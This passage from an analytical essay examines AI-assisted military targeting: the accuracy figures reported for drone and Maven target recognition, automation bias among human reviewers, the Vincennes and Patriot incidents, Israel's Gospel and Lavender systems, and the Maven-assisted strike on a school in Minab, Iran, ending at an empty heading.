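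Ukrainian developers are fairly confident that their systems can detect camouflaged targets. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system capable of recognizing seven types* (2024) reports one company's claim that the system it sells could detect equipment hidden in forests and recognise targets from 150 to 800 metres away, depending on their type. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine keeps adapting to new Russian camouflage but would not give details.

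Combat footage of Russia's Lancet-3 drone is less encouraging. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes videos in which the drones hit some artillery and rocket launchers, but it found no sign of them going after camouflaged targets. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. These videos are nearly three years old, so they are weak evidence about current software, but they suggest that someone other than the developer should test claims about hidden targets.

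Recognition works much better against a plain background. By December 2025, a Ukrainian thermal camera could reliably spot Russian attack drones in the sky, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian companies unveil camera with auto-targeting module against Shahed attack drones* (2025), though its developers were still working on automatic guidance towards such fast targets. There is little in a cold sky that software could confuse with a warm drone, but it could confuse a howitzer under a net at the edge of an orchard with the branches, shadows and farm machinery nearby.

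### What the accuracy figures measure

The early figures for Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that a week into combat trials the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. But Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in early use in Somalia.

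Both could be true, because the trials may have taken place in different countries and "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its marks are wrong, and a commander needs to know both figures.

In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly in tests about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Press accounts commonly put Maven's accuracy in poor conditions below 30 per cent. These percentages don't separate missed targets from harmless objects mistaken for targets, and only the second kind of error puts civilians in danger.

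These numbers shouldn't be taken to describe Maven today. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since then, but the gains it quantifies are in speed and staffing. They include a tenfold increase in targeting speed from computer vision and a further fivefold increase from large language models, according to an unnamed official in Manson's book.

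Target recognition on drones appears to lag behind that at headquarters, where staff have more computing power and can check several sources. In March 2026 Manson said automatic target recognition on the American drones she had investigated "has not been successful". The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but engineers struggled to fit it to many different drones, and the algorithms arrived late.

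### When real targets are rare

A classifier can be very good and still be wrong about most of what it flags if few of the objects it examines are lawful targets. Suppose it examines 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are lawful targets. It correctly flags 900 of the targets (90 per cent) and wrongly flags 990 of the other 99,000 objects (1 per cent). Only about 48 per cent of its 1,890 flags are right.

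The result depends heavily on where the software is used, even if it performs equally well everywhere. In open desert near a front line, perhaps a fifth of objects are military. In a city, it might be one in 1,000. The table uses these invented proportions.

| Place | Lawful targets per 100,000 objects | Targets found | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
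|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Open desert | 20,000 | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |
| City | 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| City, higher threshold | 100 | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

In the city, 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. Raising the threshold in this example cuts false alarms by 90 per cent, but most flags are still wrong and the software now misses 30 per cent of the real targets. Results in a real city would probably be worse than those in the table, because a cluttered street also makes each object harder to recognise.

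A test in the desert can't show that a weapon is safe in a city. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 96 per cent of its software's flags were right in the desert, even if only 8 per cent would be right in a city. People using a decision-support system may reject the wrong flags, but an autonomous weapon would attack whoever or whatever it had wrongly flagged.

American planners seem to reason along these lines. They told Manson they would tolerate more errors at sea than in a city because they assume commercial ships would have had time to leave. Nearly everything left would then be a lawful target, much as in the desert example, and a weapon that missed a ship would hit only water. As in the Taiwan Strait, a commander would have to confirm that civilian ships had gone, and American crews would have to keep their own ships out of the area.

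The German research institute GIGA (2026) ranks settings similarly. Demilitarised zones might be fairly straightforward because they hold few civilians, front lines are harder because they change fast, and cities are hardest because fighters move among dense civilian populations. But even a demilitarised zone may contain a soldier who has put down his weapon.

### A fighter who gives up

Even if software labelled every object correctly, the labels wouldn't show which objects an army may lawfully attack. The Ukrainian system that can reportedly see into forests sorts objects into classes that include infantry, cars and minivans, and a minivan may be carrying ammunition or a family. De Cubber warned that software trained on military buses must not apply that training to school buses. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that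 the school in Minab, Iran, had been walled off from a naval compound about a decade before the strike. A model could have correctly labelled the school as a building without detecting that change.

The July drone attack in Zaporizhzhia shows the same gap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone's software had learned to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone hit a block of flats on its way to a petrol station, so a flying error caused the three deaths, not mistaken recognition. Even if the drone had correctly recognised a propane tank and hit it, it would have attacked a petrol station, which is a civilian object unless armed forces are using it or plan to.

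The US Army treats legality as a separate step in its exercises. Probasco lists "filtering down to the lawful valid targets" after soldiers have found, identified and located the candidates.

A person's status is harder to establish than an object's, because it depends on what he is doing and why. A farmer with a rifle may have the same outline as a fighter. Maven's early users had to decide whether to mark people on the screen with a box or a solid blob, since a blob might hide whether the object on a man's shoulder was a weapon. Knowing who someone is doesn't establish his status either. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media, has offered its services to Ukraine, but a correct match would only give a soldier's name, not show whether he was still fighting. Lavender, an Israeli system, was reportedly used for the harder task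 of judging status, rating people in Gaza as likely militants.

Article 41 of the 1977 Protocol protects surrendering and badly wounded soldiers as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. A soldier who surrenders must make his intention clear. If a sniper waiting for a shot and a soldier bleeding to death are both lying still in a field at night, a thermal camera may show the same shape for both, yet the law allows an attack only on the sniper.

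Determining status therefore takes more than recognition. A classifier learns which label goes with which image. If the same image can belong to a lawful target or to a protected person, more training images of the same kind won't separate them, because the image doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes them. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman similarly explains that a drone's software compares the camera image with stored examples and doesn't "understand" the situation as an operator does.

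More information would sometimes help. Ten minutes of earlier video might show that a man on the ground was wounded in an explosion. Software could also learn that raised hands usually mean surrender. But soldiers surrender in many ways, such as waving a shirt, throwing down a rifle or following a drone towards enemy lines, and some only pretend to surrender. Anyone judging this behaviour has to work out what the person intends.

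A human drone pilot sees the same ambiguous picture and can also get it wrong, but he can circle, ask troops nearby what they saw, or wait for the man to move. Designers could give software some of these abilities. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that large language models can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. The argument therefore applies to image classifiers, which most of these weapons use, but not to every possible machine. However, advising an analyst about an enemy's plans is very different from deciding within seconds whether a man on the ground has surrendered.

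Under Article 50 of the Protocol, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. To apply this rule to an autonomous weapon, somebody has to set the minimum confidence score the software must reach before the weapon attacks. Choosing this engineering setting means deciding how much doubt is acceptable before attacking a person who may be a civilian.

### Weighing harm against advantage

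Software can supply part of what a commander needs to judge proportionality. It can count people near a target, estimate how far a given warhead's fragments will fly, and compare the likely harm from a shell with that from a small drone. These are questions of fact, and software may well answer them better and faster than a tired officer.

Comparing the expected civilian deaths with the military advantage is different, because the advantage depends on the commander's plan and on what the enemy is likely to do next. Suppose that a strike on the howitzer in the orchard has a one-in-ten chance of killing each of the four people in the farmhouse, so that the expected number of deaths is 0.4. A commander might reasonably accept that risk if the gun is about to shell a road full of evacuees, but the same risk could be excessive if the gun has run out of ammunition and its crew is preparing to tow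 it away for repair.

There are also no correct answers from which a classifier could learn whether the harm from an attack was excessive, because lawyers who agree on every fact of the attack may still disagree about that. Developers can check whether software recognizes a howitzer because people can agree that a photograph shows one. Software trained on past decisions about excessive harm would learn how certain officers had decided, including their mistakes.

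A commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage herself beforehand and set a limit, for example that a munition must break off if it detects any person within 100 metres. The software then has only to detect people. This can work when the limit is strict and the people are in the open. It works badly for a family inside a farmhouse, because a camera can't see through the roof.

### The comparison with soldiers

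Supporters of these weapons reply that people also misidentify targets, so software should be compared with soldiers rather than with perfection. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. Arkin's case for robots without fear or anger depends on the same comparison.

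The principle is right, since people living near a front have good reason to prefer whichever makes fewer fatal mistakes, human or machine. But the 2024 figures don't support the reply, because the human analysts did better. A machine could still improve on their 16 per cent error rate.

Those figures may also understate what software adds, because people can look at only a fraction of the images. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If analysts had time to review a tenth of the images with 84 per cent accuracy, they would find 8.4 of every 100 targets, while software that was 60 per cent accurate but examined every image would find 60. During one American raid, Maven spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is a much stronger argument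 for letting software search than for letting it decide, because examining more images also produces more false alarms.

Single cases are hard to interpret. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Software might have helped by spotting children near the car. But the people watching had correctly seen a man driving around and loading containers, and they mistook an aid worker's errands for preparations to attack. A program that labelled the car, the man and the containers would not have corrected that mistake.

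A proper comparison would test people and software on the same scenes, with the same time and information, and the testers would know which people and objects were lawful targets. It would count missed targets separately from civilians wrongly flagged, and break down the results by deserts, villages and cities. It should include people who surrender or are wounded, as well as vehicles. It should also test people and software working together, since armies mostly use these systems that way. To measure performance in war, researchers would need to know how often soldiers and machines correctly held fire as well as how often they killed the wrong person, because ten wrongful deaths in 100 encounters with civilians is a much higher error rate than ten in 100,000.

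Armed forces hold most of this information, in test results, drone video and records of the targets that officers accepted or rejected. Their contractors hold much of the training and test data. Little of it reaches outsiders, and Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt for years from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. Some people told Manson that Maven tags every piece of data so that investigators could trace a decision. If so, the US military could probably make part of the comparison now, because its records would show how an operator or a machine identified the people in a strike. Finding out who they really were usually takes hospital records and testimony from witnesses and families, and a force that fights from a distance may have nobody there to collect this evidence.

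## How well people check a machine's advice

If software marks a tractor as a howitzer, the officer who reviews the mark is supposed to catch the mistake. She may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Or she may show algorithm aversion and reject the machine's advice even when it is right, such as a warning that there are people in a farmhouse.

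*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the officer approves a strike on the tractor. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. If the software never marks the family in the farmhouse, the officer may not think to look for them. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no bad advice to question. Tesla's president made this kind of error in 2016 while trying out the company's Autopilot. He wrote in an email that he had missed his exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls.

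### When the software improves

People tend to check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues in their West Point study, found that people made more errors from insufficient checking when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has accepted 500 correct marks in a row has little reason to study the next one, and she gets less practice at finding mistakes. Analysts raised a similar worry after the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the crew stalled the plane after the autopilot shut off.

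Suppose an officer reviews 100 marks a day and ten are wrong. She expects mistakes and catches eight, so two get through. The developers then improve the software until only one mark in 100 is wrong. She relaxes and catches just one mistake in five, so an average of 0.8 get through each day. Wrongful strikes have fallen by only 60 per cent, although the software makes 90 per cent fewer mistakes. The bigger danger is that snow or new camouflage could push the software back to ten wrong marks a day without her noticing. Eight would then get through, four times as many as before the improvement.

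Unreliable machines can dull attention too. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one of them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Pressing "accept" on a machine's advice can become the same sort of habit.

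### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how people respond to advice. Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by a few features. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more pictures with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed team member offered an opinion, and the respondent could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had gone through extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

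People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after an algorithm advised them. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with more background and dropped to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it before they know enough to see where it fails.

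These figures don't measure over-reliance, because they count every change of mind, including those where good advice led someone to correct a mistake. There were also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A smaller but more useful result concerns people who had done badly when practising. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. That suggests that knowledge of AI helps people choose when to take the machine's advice, though those who had it may have differed in other ways.

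### Cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The test had ten timed tasks, with advice that was randomly right or wrong. The researchers counted mistakes only on the easier tasks where an algorithm gave the advice. In the harder tasks, the picture hid one of the three identifying features, so nobody could check the advice properly.

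| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Counted trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right advice, share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the counted trials, including the roughly half in which the algorithm was right and could not have misled anyone. The rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are the better guide to how often people accept a machine's wrong advice, because they cover only trials in which the algorithm was wrong. They are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and trust in AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

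Even the adjusted rates probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. The aircraft was either friendly or hostile, so wrong advice could mislead only someone whose first answer was right, but the totals seem to include trials in which the person had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. If people's first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in the practice rounds, wrong advice changed a correct answer about one time in ten for cadets and one time in three for the public.

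A similar problem makes the rejection rate of about 45 per cent hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But they appear to count as a rejection every trial in which the advice was right and the person didn't switch. A cadet who had already answered correctly had no reason to switch, because the advice agreed with that answer. At the cadets' practice scores, this would have happened about three times in four. So the figure can't show how often either group distrusted good advice, or whether the groups differed.

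The gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The public's practice score of 52 per cent is about what guessing would give. A person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so not everyone who followed wrong advice was biased. Adjusting for practice scores deals with some of this. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had finished testing (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it hadn't (4.6 per cent), while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

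Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain this, but say they can't prove it. The academy also selects its students, and more of them had studied science or engineering than the public had (59 per cent against 36). And the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots were far more familiar.

The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. The shape-matching task had a definite right answer, and nobody's life depended on the result. The test couldn't detect errors of omission, because everyone answered before receiving any advice. An officer using the Maven Smart System, by contrast, may see the software's box around an object before she has formed her own view of it, which could make her more likely than the cadets to follow wrong advice (an error of commission).

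### The airliner over the Gulf

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from an airport that fighter jets also used.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, describes how the mistakes accumulated. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and linked it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule and missed the flight, partly because the room was dark and the plane was late. The captain then asked about the aircraft by its track number, unaware that the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet descending towards a carrier. He therefore heard that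 the supposed fighter was descending, while his ship's radar showed the airliner climbing.

Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, but their claim that Aegis had identified the airliner goes too far. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking US officer, wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that Aegis had never been presented as able to identify types of aircraft, which people had to do. The crew overrode correct data in the sense that they acted on a belief that the radar contradicted. But there is little sign that anyone read the right altitude and chose to disbelieve it, and the computer's renumbering seems to have helped mislead them. Crowe recommended considering a display that would show directly whether an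 aircraft was ascending or descending.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, made nearly the opposite mistake by trusting Aegis too much. He saw the aircraft climbing, detected no radar emissions typical of a fighter and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't pass this on, because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis ship had a better picture.

### The Patriot batteries

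In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked a third aircraft, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

Patriot works much like Aegis. In semi-automatic mode it identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. Requiring human confirmation didn't prevent these attacks because the crew trusted the classification.

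The Army had encouraged that trust. Its 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence. Yet the Army already knew about the weakness. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises and tests.

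SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets. A greater role might not have changed much by itself. The control station shows the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A crew member who doubted an icon would have had little except the computer's own output to check it against. British investigators thought the crew that shot down the British aircraft would have been more likely to recognise it if they had understood the wider operational picture.

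More caution would also have carried a risk. Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, and a crew that stopped to question each classification might have let one through.

### Training, time and a second source

Teaching people to doubt machines in general is not enough. The Navy taught Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement more than the Army taught Patriot crews to, but the crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, still shot down an airliner. A Navy manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, but told crews who were short of time to treat an aircraft that didn't reply correctly as an enemy. A crew following the manual could distrust the equipment and still fire at the wrong plane. Experience alone isn't enough either. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that in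 its contributors' tests, human experts often struggled to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them.

Training on the failures of a particular system looks more promising. An army could insert known mistakes into the marks that officers review, as airport security services add images of fake weapons to luggage scans. Officers would keep finding errors even as the software improved, and the army would learn how many they missed. The finding about varied accuracy suggests that this could work, but neither the aircraft experiments nor the two accidents involved this kind of training.

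The evidence that more time helps people check a machine's advice is weaker than it seems. Crowe put the Vincennes captain's decision time at less than five minutes, with 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Another minute might have helped. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had shorter time limits and less complete pictures, so the effect of time is unclear. Extra time also helps only if the person can use it to learn something. A Patriot crew with five more minutes and the same icons might have made the same choice. A headquarters working through a list of buildings, as US Central Command did with Maven's help in Iran, can often wait for new information when a ship under attack can't.

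The strongest lesson from the accidents is that a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. Suppose software makes 100 mistakes and two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, one mistake on average gets past both. If both study the same old satellite image and are misled in the same way, up to ten could get through. Adding people doesn't guarantee independence. Three others on the Vincennes supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion separately. There was an independent view aboard the Sides, but it didn't help because nobody passed it on. For the howitzer in the orchard, a new drone flight would be a better check than a second officer looking at the morning's picture.

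No experiment described here followed experienced officers as they reviewed hundreds of targets over several weeks with software that was nearly always right. Such a test could give some officers more time and others a separate source of information, then compare how many planted mistakes each group caught. It should also include scenes where the software marks nothing although a family is present, because an officer who only accepts or rejects marks could not correct that error.

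## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The wars in Gaza (from October 2023) and Iran (from February 2026) are the closest thing to such a test. In both, officers used software to work through long lists of targets at great speed, though nobody planted mistakes to see how many they would catch. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed soldiers and officials, and the armed forces concerned deny some of it and won't discuss the rest.

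### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two main systems to find targets in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024 gives the fullest description of how they work.

Gospel uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each proposed target, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of places and people to attack. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

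Lavender scores each person on how likely he is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The score can go up if he is in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changes his address or phone number, or appears in Hamas files.

Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel software found 100 a day. When the army ran low on targets early in the war, it used Gospel to find more. On November 2, 2023, it announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At Kohavi's rate, the software would have produced about 2,600 in the 26 days since the war began, so either it had become much faster or many of the 12,000 came from elsewhere.

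### The 2024 claims and Israel's denial

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects with little human oversight. Fortune (2024) summarises the main figures as a score from 1 to 100, up to 37,000 people listed and 90 per cent accuracy. In the passage Longreads (2024) reprints, one source recalls spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

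Intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90 per cent of them correct, and the army then approved its wide use, according to sources cited by Ynetnews. If the same rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. That number is uncertain because it is based on a sample. If the sample had 200 names, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 6 and 14 per cent, or roughly 2,200 to 5,200 people.

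The war itself may have increased the error rate. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Families who flee change their address, sometimes repeatedly, and some lose or replace their phones. Both changes could raise a person's score, so an error rate measured in calmer times might be too low for a displaced population.

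The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It told the Guardian that the system in question was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the three people who described Lavender's scores to the Post. The statement about analysts is easier to accept because it describes the army's directives, and it could be true even if some units ignored them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to Israel's systems.

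### Twenty seconds or five hours

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the army's target centre early in the war, and that they took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender, longer than the claimed 20 seconds. Citing this investigation, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early reports of approvals within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

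The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. In the same investigation, a person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches what +972's source described. A soldier also said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Review probably varied a great deal between units and weeks, so 20 seconds could be accurate for one officer but far from the average.

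The Vincennes and Patriot cases suggest that a second, independent source is often a better safeguard than extra time. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction from Lavender. When the war began, the army cut this to one. If a single source wrongly confirmed three in ten mistaken names, then of 1,000 people the software had wrongly flagged, all 1,000 would remain targets if nobody looked for a source, 300 if analysts needed one source, and 90 if they needed two independent sources.

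Senior commanders often couldn't tell whether a recommendation they were approving came from an algorithm or from human sources, because their daily reports didn't include that information. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. Yet an internal audit had found that one language program was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the program couldn't distinguish that use from the literal one.

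### The harm commanders accepted

Even with perfect identification, the military would still have had to decide how many bystanders a strike could kill. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a senior militant. In the Gaza war it rose to about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, according to soldiers' testimony collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence. The New York Times put it at 20. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and doesn't set such limits by category.

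If the soldiers' testimony is right, the limit on bystander deaths could account for far more deaths than the software's mistakes. In 100 strikes on supposed low-level members, an error rate of 10 per cent would put ten wrong people on the list, while a limit of 15 bystanders per strike would allow up to 1,500 to die. The actual toll could be lower, but no improvement in Lavender would have reduced the number allowed. Experts who spoke to +972 likewise attributed the destruction to human decisions.

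Some people familiar with the army's practice think the two are connected, since automation made it easy to list thousands of junior militants whom analysts previously would not have had time to pursue. Supporters reply that finding an enemy's forces faster should shorten a war and save lives. RUSI judges from the evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

Software also helped estimate how many people were near a potential target. One soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. He said the analyst estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that figure by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the case could go to a commander.

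If the mast detects 200 phones in a district of 1,000 people, the program shows that 20 per cent of them remain and gives a green light. But if half the people still there are children without phones or adults with flat batteries, 400 remain, which is 40 per cent. The district average would also not show if many families had moved into a single building. The soldier said that calling residents to ask if they were home would have been more accurate but far slower.

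### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that in the American campaign Maven put the intelligence on one display, helped staff list targets by type and rank them by importance, and proposed which unit should attack, with what weapon and from which direction. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds but that people made the final decisions on what to attack.

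American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Over the first 38 days they struck more than 13,000, or about one every four minutes. These rates for the whole force don't show how long anybody spent reviewing a target, because planners had prepared the opening strikes beforehand and many people worked at the same time.

The New Indian Express reports that staff had to assess and approve the first 1,000 or so targets within days, after diplomatic talks collapsed. Working 12 hours a day for three days, 50 reviewers could have spent an average of 108 minutes of staff time on each target, and ten reviewers about 22 minutes. Public accounts don't establish whether the actual time per target fell within that range.

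### The school at Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Outsiders know about the causes mainly from officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and said they couldn't share everything. Their account, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes a series of small, preventable failures.

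The first was an old record. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American databases still classified it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. ProPublica reports that publicly available maps had marked the school since at least 2013.

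An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that targeting staff used. The US government therefore had the correct information for about seven years, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that staff also used satellite images about seven years old, which didn't show the school. This is odd because an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the images were older than reported, or someone failed to recognise a playground in them. Newer images would have solved the first problem but perhaps not the second.

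In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff had spent hours preparing proposed target lists in earlier conflicts, but much of this work took several minutes with Maven. The Minab site was entered into the system with its old classification, and the system included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

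Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though the officials didn't know why. Maven apparently had no such function, or at least didn't perform it here. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target after the analysts do, and investigators found high confidence in the military classification at every stage, according to The New Indian Express. If each reviewer relied on the same record, their agreement was little evidence that the classification was correct, much as on the Vincennes.

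The last missing check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. ProPublica adds that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, so more than one person may have been available. Nobody from the team looked at Minab. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning.

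These specialists would have mapped where civilians lived and worked and, according to former staff, updated the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Their review had become routine but wasn't compulsory. It is unclear whether it would have exposed the mistake, because the specialists might have started from the same database. But they were the only people involved whose job was to look for civilians rather than prepare an attack.

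Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often form their own idea of what such a tool does. Palantir may be right about its contract, but that doesn't explain why officers planning a war misunderstood a product central to it, especially as Palantir employees worked at the command's headquarters to keep it running.

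### The death toll and the unpublished inquiry

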